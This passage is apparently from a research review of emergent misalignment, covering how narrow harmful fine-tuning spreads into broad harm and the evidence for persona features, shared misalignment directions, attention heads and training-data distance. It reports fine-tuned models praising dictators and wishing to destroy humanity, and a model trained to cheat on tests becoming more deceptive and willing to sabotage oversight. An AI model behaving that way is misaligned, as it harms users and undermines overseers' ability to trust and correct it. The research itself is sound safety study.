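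A result by Lim and colleagues offers one possible reason. They studied a linear network trained on clusters of inputs, where each cluster has a share p of the data. If the cluster centres are perpendicular and have length 1, the network gives the feature for a cluster a final weight of

p / (p + s)

where s is the variance within the clusters. With s = 1, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.31, and one with 5% gets 0.05. With s = 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83. When inputs vary widely, a small group of counterexamples may have little influence even after training has finished. Lu and colleagues drew their look-alikes from a set of 250, while the rest of the training data contained 21,000 examples.

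Lu and colleagues got better results by separating the look-alikes' activations from those of harmful requests before refusal training. They did this at a middle layer, with 500 harmful requests, and kept the later layers fixed. The share of new look-alikes that the two models answered rose to 83% and 85%. Safety scores rose from 72% to 81% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and fell from 93% to 91% in Llama 3 8B.

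They also derived an upper bound on the size of the kernel, based on a weighted inner product of the two activations. Separating the activations reduces this bound, but that does not guarantee a smaller kernel. The measured kernel fell substantially, but it was measured on look-alikes from the set used to separate the activations. The improvement on new look-alikes is better evidence that the change generalizes.

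The separation stage lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy on a science test from 45% to 39%, and a judge model preferred the resulting model's answers to those of the ordinary safety-trained model in only 46% of comparisons. Lu and colleagues say the model lost knowledge because nothing in their method explicitly preserves it.

Refusal examples can also repair damage from later fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues found that ten safety examples reduced the attack success rate to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. The repaired models mostly kept their general abilities, but they were not tested on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so they may refuse too much.

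Contrastive examples can correct only the confusions they cover. Harmless requests that contain alarming words teach a model to rely less on those words, but they may not stop a list format from weakening refusal. They also cannot ensure refusal when the model represents harm only weakly, as in the worked example.

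## Narrow harmful fine-tuning and the search for a shared internal cause

A list format or a shared opening word can carry the effects of fine-tuning from one request to another. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on narrow harmful data makes a model broadly harmful, as Paulo and colleagues showed with bad career advice. But the training data and the affected questions share no such obvious feature. A leading explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to represent general traits, such as those of a malicious or reckless character, and that the narrow data strengthens one of them.

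### From insecure code to unrelated questions

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 by fine-tuning models on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) report in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* that the training answers never acknowledged the flaws, such as openings that let an attacker run commands on a database. Betley and colleagues then asked the models eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. Some answers praised dictators, recommended crimes or expressed a wish to destroy humanity.

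A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded garbled text. By this measure, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, the newer GPT-4.1 about 50%, and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B 4.7%. These rates depend heavily on the questions. GPT-4o's rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance, as Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*.

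Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which users requested the same insecure code for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the flawed code alone could not explain it, and the apparent intent behind the code seemed to matter. But when Nadaf repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

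Other replications also had mixed results. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently across repeated runs in only 2 of 12 open models. Larger models were more susceptible. The misalignment appeared after the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so a developer could often avoid it by stopping training earlier. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), the effect was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data, so part of it may come from surface features of the datasets.

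### Bad advice as training data

Insecure code is an awkward dataset for studying the effect, because models trained on it often answer ordinary questions with code. Turner and colleagues (2025) therefore built datasets of harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports their finding that a 14-billion-parameter model could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying 99% coherent.

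Turner and colleagues also produced the effect with rank-1 LoRA applied to a single matrix. At that rank, B is one column and A is one row, so the update can only add a fixed vector to the matrix's output, scaled by an amount that depends on the input. A change this simple can hardly teach the model separately about dictators, crime and medicine, which suggests that it triggers something the model already has.

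OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* extended the experiments to eight subjects, including law, car maintenance and maths. For each subject, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on any of the wrong sets made it broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on the correct sets did not. The subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than the obviously wrong ones, some of which were cartoonish, such as advice never to see a doctor.

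The helpful-only version of GPT-4o, which had no safety training, became about as misaligned as the ordinary version after supervised fine-tuning on wrong answers, so loss of refusal training can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also trained o3-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers, and it also became misaligned. Since a reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written answer, they took this result as a sign that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

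Not all bad behaviour spread this way. GPT-4o fine-tuned to cheat on programming tests scored 0% on the main misalignment test, although it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight.

### A direction shared by fine-tuned models

Soligo and colleagues (2025) looked for a common cause inside models trained on different kinds of bad advice. They obtained a misalignment direction for each model as Aziz and colleagues obtained their harmfulness direction, but from misaligned and aligned answers. According to Nadaf, the directions from different models had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers.

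They then ablated the direction taken from layer 24 of one model. Ablating it at every layer reduced that model's rate of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, and ablating it only at layer 24 reduced the rate to 4%. Ablating the same direction in two models fine-tuned on other data reduced their misalignment by 78% and 90%. Adding the direction to the original model made that model misaligned.

All the models were LoRA fine-tunes of one released model, so the agreement might not extend to unrelated models. Drake and Eberstadt found weaker agreement even within one family. They compared misalignment directions from the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-32B and got a cosine similarity of 0.80, but much of that similarity came from features common to most activations. After they corrected for these features, the similarity fell to 0.31, which still indicates some shared structure.

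Soligo and colleagues built their direction from an already misaligned model, so they could only infer that the direction had mattered before fine-tuning.

### Persona features and persona vectors

To find out what such directions represent, the OpenAI researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a dictionary. Their dictionary had 2.1 million features, each with its own direction.

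For each feature, they measured how much its average activation on the test questions rose after fine-tuning on wrong answers. They kept the 1,000 features that rose most, then steered models along each one. Ten of these features affected misalignment most strongly. Steering the original GPT-4o toward any of the ten produced misaligned answers, and steering the misaligned models away from it reduced such answers.

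The most effective feature was most active on pretraining text in which morally questionable characters speak, so the researchers called it the toxic persona feature. Several others responded to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice. In their experiments, the change in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones. The feature also rose substantially when only 5% of a dataset was bad, whereas misaligned answers first appeared at shares between 25% and 75%.

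"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" proposes that a model learns many characters from pretraining text. In this account, fine-tuning on bad medical advice strengthens a malicious or sarcastic character because that makes the advice more probable and so lowers the training loss. The same character also behaves badly in other contexts. Some of the reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning wrote in their reasoning that they were adopting a "bad boy persona".

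The evidence points to a group of related traits, though, rather than a single one. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors. Models trained on insecure code more often gave responses that expressed a desire for control or violated privacy, and models trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice.

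Chen and colleagues (2025) started from a named trait instead. To obtain an "evil" persona vector, they prompted a model to show the trait and then to suppress it, kept the answers that a judge model rated as suitable, and took the difference between the two sets' average activations. They could use the resulting vectors to predict how fine-tuning would change a model's personality. *Concept Influence* adds that the vectors can identify training data that will cause a trait, which makes it possible to screen a dataset before using it.

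Nadaf lists several limits that Chen and colleagues acknowledge. When they used the vectors to monitor prompts, much of the correlation came from differences between types of prompt, and it shrank once they controlled for prompt type. Negative traits also tended to change together, so a prediction for one trait may partly reflect another.

### Evidence that the trait predates fine-tuning

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted persona vectors from 17 checkpoints of Olmo 3's pretraining. Vectors extracted after only 0.22% of pretraining still steered the finished chat model towards traits such as evil and sycophancy, although their cosine similarity to the final vectors was only about 0.3. The results were similar for a second model. They are good evidence that pretraining produces such directions, but the study did not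 test whether harmful fine-tuning uses them.

Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process the same answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the answer's words were identical, any difference in activations had to come from how the prompt described the speaker. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf combined the main differences into a small set of directions, called a subspace. The subspaces from four subject areas, including code and medicine, overlapped by 51%, compared with less than 0.1% for random ones.

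Removing the subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time, while a random vector of the same length had no effect.

The model trained without the subspace also stopped giving bad advice on the subject it had trained on, so the intervention may have prevented it from learning the bad advice, not only from generalizing it to other subjects. Removing the subspace from an already misaligned model eliminated only 36% of the misalignment, whereas Soligo and colleagues eliminated almost all of it with a direction taken from the misaligned model. Much of what sustains the behaviour after training may therefore lie outside the subspace that Nadaf found beforehand.

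Nadaf also measured the effect of the first training step on unrelated questions, using a version of the kernel based on gradient signs, as Malladi and colleagues did for Adam. The score was the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one. In 69% of 75 groups of questions, the first step on insecure code raised this score more than the first step on the educational version did. The size of a group's first-step effect also predicted how far its score moved during training, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80.

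This fits the idea that the effects of fine-tuning spread through similarities already in the model. But the difference between the two versions was only about 7% of their shared effect, and the gradient of ordinary chat data had a higher cosine similarity to the misalignment score than the gradient of insecure code did (0.023 versus 0.019). Most of the first-step effect therefore seems to come from something other than harmful intent.

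Fine-tuning may also change the representations it uses. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), models fine-tuned on harmful data gave more extreme and less consistent answers when they filled in questionnaires as different characters. In one large model, the representations of those characters also varied along fewer dimensions after fine-tuning. A kernel computed before fine-tuning would not reflect such changes.

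### Why training favours the general solution

A model that learns to give bad medical advice often becomes harmful in other areas too, though it could learn the narrow behaviour alone. According to Drake and Eberstadt's summary, Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that this happens because the broad solution has lower loss than the narrow one. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes the same idea in terms of gradient descent, which finds a steeper path to low loss by adjusting a persona than by learning the narrow behaviour.

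An invented model with two parameters shows how this can happen. For a medical question, the score for giving harmful advice has the gradient (3, 1). The first entry reflects a general harmful trait, and the second reflects a habit limited to medicine. For an unrelated question, the gradient is (3, 0). Training has to raise the medical score by 10. Gradient descent changes the parameters by (3, 1), which raises the medical score by 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10 and the unrelated score by 3 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 9.

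The developer could teach only the narrow habit by adding a strong penalty for any change in the answers to unrelated questions. This would keep the first parameter at zero, so the second would have to rise by 10. The parameters would move a distance of 10 instead of about 3.2, which makes the general solution more efficient. The narrow solution is also less stable, because if the developer dropped the penalty and kept raising the medical score, the parameters would again move mostly along the general trait.

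Drake and Eberstadt's experiments suggest that the advantage of the general solution depends on the training method. When they trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64, and full fine-tuning produced almost none. They propose that a low-rank update is too constrained to encode a separate solution for insecure code, so training relies on the persona already in the model. Two smaller Qwen models did not show this pattern. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice still produced misaligned answers about 22% of the time.

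Full fine-tuning also moved the activations slightly away from the misalignment direction, while LoRA moved them towards it at every rank tested. If both methods had stayed close to linear, we would expect their effects to be more similar at high rank, based on the result by Malladi and colleagues. The learning rates also differed, but full fine-tuning on insecure code produced little misalignment at every learning rate Drake and Eberstadt tried.

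If the persona spreads because it lowers the loss, removing that advantage should prevent the spread. One method, inoculation, adds framing to the training prompts so that the bad behaviour is unsurprising, and changing the model's general character then lowers the loss less. In Drake and Eberstadt's test, inoculation reduced misaligned answers from 4.75% to 0%, and the share of coherent code rose from 65% to 87%.

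When Drake and Eberstadt pushed the activations away from the persona while fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the rate of misaligned answers rose from about 24% to 50%. They suggest that training compensated for the push. Chen and colleagues use the same effect in reverse by adding the unwanted vector during training and removing it afterwards. This reduces the pressure during training to strengthen the trait in the model's own parameters.

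### Attention heads that recur across fine-tunes

Models can share a direction but produce it in different ways. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the parts responsible in three LoRA fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They examined attention heads, the separate units within each attention layer (this model has 16 in each of its 36 layers).

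For each fine-tuned model, they computed a misalignment direction at layer 23 from 50 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers. They then copied the output of each of the 368 attention heads below that layer, one at a time, from the fine-tuned model into the original model and measured how far this moved the activation towards the misalignment direction. The three heads that ranked among the top five in every fine-tuned model were heads 1 and 4 in layer 21 and head 3 in layer 18, counting from zero.

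As each model wrote its answers, they replaced the outputs of its top five heads with those of the original model to see whether the heads affected behaviour. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of five heads from the same layers.

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers, no replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
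| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers did not become less coherent. Much of the misalignment in the financial and sports models therefore depends on these heads, but more than half of the medical model's misalignment remained.

Haseeb and Tahir also tested whether the three shared heads have the same function in each fine-tuned model. They transplanted the heads' outputs from one model into another and measured the receiving model's preference for misaligned over aligned answers. A recovery of 1 means the transplant had the same effect as the receiving model's own heads. Average recovery ranged from 0.59, when outputs from the medical model were placed in the financial model, to 1.19, when outputs from the sports model were placed in the medical model. The heads are therefore partly interchangeable, at least when the models score fixed answers.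 Haseeb and Tahir did not test whether the transplants have the same effect when a model writes freely.

The replacement and transplant tests used only nine questions, all the fixed answers came from the medical model, and each dataset had one training run. The heads may only pass on changes made in earlier layers, so the experiment doesn't show which parameter updates caused the misalignment.

### What a shared trait predicts about unseen inputs

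The persona account is a special case of the explanation by similarity. The trait could have its own entry in each input's gradient, as harm did in the worked kernel example. If that entry is much larger than those for topic, language and format, changing the topic has little effect on how similar two inputs are. Harm should then appear wherever the model can express the trait, even in situations very unlike the training data. For example, the model has more opportunity to express it when asked what it would do as ruler of the world than when asked to add two numbers.

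The broad effects of bad advice in eight subjects fit this prediction, but they are uneven. In one of Nadaf's tests, a fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers in 58 of 83 groups of questions, and in some of those groups it did so almost half the time. Training on bad financial advice raised the log-probability score for misaligned medical answers by 51, while training on bad medical advice raised the score for misaligned financial answers by only 11. A single trait could still produce these differences if some questions give it more chance to affect the answer or some datasets strengthen it more.

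*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that a model's activations on the test questions before harmful fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores on them afterwards. That result is compatible with some questions leaving more room for the trait than others, but also with an explanation that needs no persona. Nadaf, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) propose that training on one feature also affects nearby features, and that pretraining determines which features are close. If so, harm should weaken as inputs become less similar to the training data, even when they leave just as much room for a malicious character.

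## Whether distance from the training data predicts where behaviour changes

If the effects of fine-tuning weaken with distance from the training data, a developer could estimate in advance which requests fine-tuning will affect. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested this on six open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. They produced 12 fine-tuned models using four harmful datasets (insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice), updating all the parameters rather than training a LoRA adapter.

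### A distance measured before harmful fine-tuning

Li and colleagues drew their test prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. They sampled 2,000 prompts and, to find those that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way, told a small Qwen model to be evil and had it answer them all. They kept the 822 prompts whose answers GPT-5.4 scored above 50 for evilness on a scale of 0 to 100. GPT-5.4 later scored the fine-tuned models' answers in the same way.

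Before the harmful fine-tuning, the researchers ran each model on the training and test prompts and recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt. They averaged the training prompts' activations to get a centroid, then measured each test prompt's distance from it as one minus the cosine similarity between the prompt's activation and the centroid. For example, if two training prompts had activations (2, 4) and (4, 2), the centroid would be (3, 3), and a test prompt with activation (1, 7) would have a distance of 0.2.

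The kernel formula loosely justifies this measure. If there were only one parameter matrix, each input had one token, and every training example had the same backward signal, the examples' combined effect on a test prompt would be proportional to the inner product of the prompt's activation and the centroid. Real training doesn't meet these conditions, so distance should predict the spread of harm imperfectly at best.

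Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into bins of up to 20, and compared each bin's distance with its average evilness score after fine-tuning. The Spearman rank correlation averaged −0.73 over the 12 fine-tuned models and was negative in all of them, so prompts further from the training data tended to draw less harmful answers. Before harmful fine-tuning, the average correlation for the same models was only −0.07.

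Li and colleagues measured the distances after these models had already gone through chat and safety training. The similarities therefore existed before the harmful fine-tuning, but some may have come from the chat and safety training instead of pretraining.

### Bins, layers and open-ended prompts

Averaging over bins makes a correlation look stronger because much of the variation between individual prompts cancels out. If the relationship is linear and the remaining variation is random, a correlation of only about −0.23 across individual prompts is enough to produce −0.73 across bins of 20. Distance would then explain about 5% of the variation between prompts, so a developer could use it to compare large groups of requests but not to predict the answer to a single one. However, binning can't create a trend where none exists, and the same procedure showed almost no trend before fine-tuning.

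Li and colleagues also reported each model's correlation at the layer where it was strongest, which makes the figures somewhat optimistic. The pattern appeared across many other layers, so it doesn't depend on that choice. The distance measure mattered more. For Gemma 3 trained on insecure code, replacing cosine distance with straight-line distance reversed the sign of the correlation. The activations in that layer differed greatly in length but hardly in angle, so straight-line distance mostly measured differences in length.

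The judge was only moderately reliable. Its scores correlated at 0.60 with a human's on 200 answers, and about as well with those of two other AI models on 1,000 answers. Random errors by the judge would weaken the measured link with distance, but a tendency to score answers to certain kinds of prompt more harshly could strengthen it.

A more serious problem is that some prompts, such as requests for advice, leave more room for a harmful answer than others. GPT-5.4 rated how open-ended each prompt was, and for all three advice datasets, the more open-ended prompts were closer to the training data. In those cases, prompts near the training data may have drawn more harmful answers because they were more open-ended, rather than because they were closer.

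In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) had an AI model label 240 prompts by how easily each allowed a coherent harmful answer. After harmful fine-tuning, prompts that allowed such an answer more easily generally received more misaligned answers.

Insecure code is the better test of distance because open-endedness was not strongly linked to distance in that dataset. On the unfiltered set of 2,000 prompts, the correlations for four models trained on insecure code still ranged from −0.64 to −0.86.

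### The same content in another format

Li and colleagues rewrote three datasets in a different format, without changing their content, to test whether format affects the spread of harm. A model trained on one of them learns unpopular tastes. In the original, a user asks what kind of music the model likes, and the model answers that it has a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos. In the rewritten version, the user asks for a function that returns the model's favourite kind of music, and the function returns the same sentence. They similarly turned bad medical advice into code, and insecure code into programming advice.

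They then asked the models the eight open-ended questions from the original study of emergent misalignment. Training on the code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average than training on the same content as advice or chat. This fits the distance account, since the questions are written as ordinary chat. But part of the drop may be because models trained on code tend to answer in code, and incoherent answers don't count as misaligned.

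Askin and colleagues combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization) and fine-tuned a model on harmful answers for each of the 12 combinations. Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same subject. It also spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both let the model tell the user directly what to do.

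The training task also affected the overall amount of harm. With a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the average misalignment rate over all 12 combinations was 24% after training on harmful summaries and 63% after training on harmful tutoring. Averaged by training subject instead, the rates ranged only from 46% to 48%. The task in a request can therefore matter more than its topic.

### Misalignment directions from different datasets

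Format also affects the evidence for a shared misalignment direction, which earlier work found in models trained on different kinds of bad advice. Li and colleagues computed misalignment directions for models trained on a wider range of data. In Olmo 3.1, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77 across layers. The average was −0.04 between medical advice and insecure code, and 0.18 between financial advice and insecure code.

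In Qwen2.5-32B, the directions from bad medical advice and unpopular tastes had a similarity of 0.80, although the two datasets have little content in common. The similarity was only 0.46 between the directions from bad medical advice and the same advice written as code. The agreement in earlier studies may therefore partly reflect the advice format of their datasets. The same caveat applies to the attention heads that Haseeb and Tahir found in three models, since all three were fine-tuned on bad advice.

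Li and colleagues then ablated directions in the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. Ablating the model's own misalignment direction reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it from 4.5% to 15.3%. If both directions represented the same harmful trait, the second ablation should have reduced misalignment too.

This is one test on one pair of models, without a comparison to random directions, so it does not show why misalignment rose. The insecure-code direction may contain something that helped the medical model behave well. Removing the direction may also have disturbed the model more generally.

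### Fine-tuning compared with an evil prompt

If harmful fine-tuning simply switched a model to an evil character, the model should behave like one that a developer has told to be evil. Li and colleagues compared the two in four models. They also tried placing eight examples of evil answers in the prompt. They measured distance from the insecure-code data. They used the unfiltered prompts because they had selected the other 822 using an evil prompt.

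| Source of harmful behaviour | Average correlation with distance | Range across models | Average evilness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | −0.75 | −0.86 to −0.64 | 27.7 |
| Instruction to be evil | −0.08 | −0.66 to +0.69 | 49.9 |
| Eight evil examples in the prompt | +0.43 | −0.01 to +0.77 | 17.5 |

Only fine-tuning produced a consistent negative correlation, so its effects differ from those of instructing a model to be evil. But the correlation with that instruction varied widely between models. In Olmo 3.1, it was −0.66, almost the same as the −0.65 after fine-tuning.

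Li and colleagues conclude that a general evil persona doesn't fully explain emergent misalignment. Their evidence counts against a persona that appears equally in every situation. It is weaker evidence against the idea that fine-tuning strengthens a trait the model already has, because a model could express such a trait more strongly in situations that resemble the training data.

The comparison could also have controlled for open-endedness, since a model told to be evil should do more harm when a prompt leaves more room for it. However, Li and colleagues ran it only with distances from insecure code, which were not strongly linked to open-endedness. Repeating it with distances from the advice datasets would test the results that open-endedness might explain.

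### Paraphrases and appended tokens

Distance was no longer a useful predictor of behaviour changes when the researchers changed a prompt's wording but kept its meaning. They made 200 versions of each of the eight standard questions by adding one or a few random tokens at the end, and sampled 30 answers to each version. These additions changed the models' behaviour considerably, with an average spread in evilness of 52 to 74 points between versions of the same question, depending on the model. The researchers also tested 100 paraphrases of the questions.

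They tried to predict the changes from distance, from a misalignment direction, and from a new direction fitted for this purpose. The fitted direction v came from a regression on the 822 Chatbot Arena prompts. For a prompt whose original-model activation is x, the predicted evilness is

(x − μ) · v

where μ is the training centroid. The regression chooses v to bring the predictions close to the fine-tuned model's actual scores, with a penalty on the length of v.

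Unlike distance, this predictor depends on which way a prompt lies from the centroid. If v were (100, 200), a prompt at an offset of (0.2, 0.1) from the centroid would score 40, and an equally distant prompt at (−0.2, 0.1) would score 0.

| Model and training data | Change to the prompt | Distance | Misalignment direction | Fitted direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical | Appended tokens | −0.06 | +0.34 | +0.53 |
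| Qwen2.5-32B, medical | Paraphrase | −0.23 | +0.24 | +0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B, insecure code | Appended tokens | −0.10 | −0.06 | +0.55 |
| Gemma 3 27B, insecure code | Paraphrase | −0.03 | +0.21 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, insecure code | Appended tokens | −0.12 | +0.69 | +0.75 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, insecure code | Paraphrase | +0.07 | +0.15 | +0.33 |

The numbers are Spearman correlations with evilness, again after binning. A useful distance measure would have a strongly negative correlation, while the other two measures would need strongly positive ones. Only the fitted direction worked consistently, and its correlations for paraphrases were modest.

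A developer can compute distance before fine-tuning, but fitting the direction v requires the fine-tuned model's answers to hundreds of prompts. The formula also gives a prompt exactly at the centroid a score of zero, although harm should be greatest there if distance predicts it. The success of v shows that the original activations contain information about where harm will appear, but not that this information is closeness to the training data.

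Similarity of activations did predict the effect of larger changes in context. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on bad advice, using a form of inoculation in which an instruction to be a malicious, evil assistant preceded every training example. When tested without any such instruction, the 7-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time. The original instruction raised the rate to 48.1%, and some other instructions also brought the behaviour back.

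The models gave misaligned answers more often when an instruction brought their activations closer to those of the training examples. The Spearman correlations were 0.89 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger, compared with 0.67 and 0.51 for similarity between the texts of the instructions. Kwon and colleagues chose the best layer and measured similarity after fine-tuning, so their result supports a link between activations and behaviour but does not show that the link existed beforehand.

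### Prompts whose activations shift together

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* comes closer to testing whether the relevant information dates from pretraining. The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on risky financial advice or insecure code. They then tried to predict how harmless the fine-tuned models' answer to each question would be, using the activations that the question produced before fine-tuning.

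A regression predicted scores from the squared projections of each activation onto 150 random directions. On held-out questions, it explained roughly 20% to 50% of the variation in scores. Activations from the pretrained model, which had no chat or safety training, worked about as well as those from the chat model, so at least some of the information must have been present after pretraining.

But these predictions didn't use the training data, so they can't show that similarity to that data was responsible. The regression may have detected which questions allow harmful answers. The researchers note that a model's state before fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning the same model on different datasets led to different scores for individual questions.

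In a second test, the researchers compared the prompts directly with the training data. They found the 128 main directions in which the training prompts' activations varied before fine-tuning, and measured how much of each test prompt's activation lay along them. They then checked how well they could reconstruct the shift in each test prompt's activation during fine-tuning from the shifts in the training prompts' activations.

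Test prompts that overlapped more with the training prompts shifted in more similar ways. With last-token activations at layer 32, in the middle of the model, a curve based on the overlap explained 84% of the variation in how similar the shifts were. Overlap with random directions explained only 3%. At layer 64, the last layer, the figures were 26% and 4%. When the researchers instead averaged activations over all prompt tokens, overlap with the training prompts explained 25% at layer 32 and 18% at layer 64.

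The result at layer 32 matches the similarity claim's prediction, but it concerns activations, and two prompts can have similar activation shifts without producing equally harmful answers. Random directions are also a weak baseline, because ordinary prompts share many features that random directions don't capture. All these tests used one family of models.

The same researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules to test whether the course of training affects how far harm spreads. Lower loss on the training data generally went with more harm elsewhere. On test sets of at least 200 questions, no schedule with a lower loss beat one with a higher loss by more than about four points on a 100-point safety scale. This suggests that the spread was not an accident of one training path, though it doesn't show what determined it.

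### Changing the pretraining data

All the evidence so far comes from models that were already pretrained. To change the pretraining itself, Askin and colleagues trained small models from scratch on an artificial language. Each input contains a task label and a sequence of three to six hidden "steps", each written as a short string of tokens. The domain determines which steps can occur and in what order, and the task determines which of them belong in the answer.

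Askin and colleagues pretrained a model on tasks that each have two valid answers, with examples of both. In one task, for example, the model can repeat either the last step or the first. They call one answer aligned and the other misaligned, although neither is harmful. They then fine-tuned the model to always give the aligned answer, and afterwards briefly fine-tuned it on misaligned answers for one task in one domain.

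The researchers had built the language, so they could set the similarity between domains and between tasks. Misaligned answers spread more when either similarity was higher, and task similarity had the stronger effect. This is experimental evidence that similarity affects spread, but the experiment varied similarity in how the data was constructed, not in the model's activations.

They then pretrained four models on data that was 32.5%, 55%, 77.5% or 100% misaligned answers. They fine-tuned each model separately on the easiest task, which asks for the first or last step, and on the hardest, which asks for every step in a certain hidden group.

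Fine-tuning on the easy task led to misaligned answers in 15% to 18% of the other cases, whichever pretraining data the model had seen. With the hard task, the share rose from about 7% when the pretraining data had the fewest misaligned answers to about 15% when it had the most. The share also rose from 20% to 37% of the misalignment rate on the trained task and domain, so stronger learning there does not fully explain the wider spread.

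This is evidence that pretraining data can make the effects of fine-tuning spread further, but only for a task that the model had not learned well. Askin and colleagues suggest that for hard tasks, the model must be pretrained on the misaligned answers to build representations that connect different domains, but they did not measure those representations in this experiment.

The reported shares may also include misaligned answers that the models already gave before the last fine-tuning, and more exposure in pretraining could have made such answers more common. However, this is unlikely to explain the whole increase, because both tasks started from the same four models and the results for the easy task were nearly constant. Whether the finding holds for natural language is unknown, since testing it would require pretraining large models repeatedly on different data.

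### Local spread and a shared trait

Fine-tuning can cause harmful behaviour in a narrow area even when the training data contains no harmful trait. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on acceptable answers about choosing animals by sex for breeding. The share of misaligned answers to questions about gender equality among people rose from at most 3.4% to between 29% and 51%, but it stayed below 2% on the standard questions for emergent misalignment.

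The training and test questions had very similar activations before fine-tuning, and their activations shifted in similar ways during it. This similarity is expected, because Bakman and colleagues wrote the test questions to resemble the training data. But in a parallel experiment on privacy, rewording the test questions reduced the effect without removing it, so shared words were only part of the cause.

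*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models and 13 datasets and found that fine-tuned models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave badly in very different ways. This is also not what we would expect from a single harmful trait, which should lead to similar kinds of harm after training on different datasets.

None of this rules out a shared trait, because the kernel adds up contributions from all the features two inputs share. Suppose a gradient has three entries, for a general harmful trait, the advice format and the code format. Suppose also that harmful advice has the gradient (1, 2, 0) and insecure code has (1, 0, 2). The kernel between two pieces of harmful advice is 5, and the kernel between harmful advice and insecure code is 1. Training on harmful advice then affects other harmful advice most, but it also has some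 effect on insecure code through the shared trait.

If advice datasets gave the misalignment direction (1, 2, 0) and code datasets gave (1, 0, 2), with entries for a common trait, advice and code, two advice datasets would have a cosine similarity of 1, while advice and code would have a similarity of 0.2. The low similarities that Li and colleagues found between formats are therefore compatible with a common trait that makes up only part of each direction. Ablating the direction (1, 2, 0) removes the advice part along with the trait, so a large fall in misalignment afterwards doesn't show that the trait alone was responsible.

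The example does not explain why ablating the insecure-code direction made the medical model worse. Removing the part of (1, 2, 0) that lies along (1, 0, 2) leaves (0.8, 2, −0.4), which would slightly weaken the trait. Either the two directions also contain features that counteract each other, or the ablation had side effects.

Researchers could separate the trait's effect from that of local similarity by isolating the trait across several formats, removing only the trait, and testing prompts that give equal opportunity for harmful responses. The remaining harm should be concentrated near the training data if local similarity also matters, and should be small at any distance if the trait accounts for nearly all the effect.

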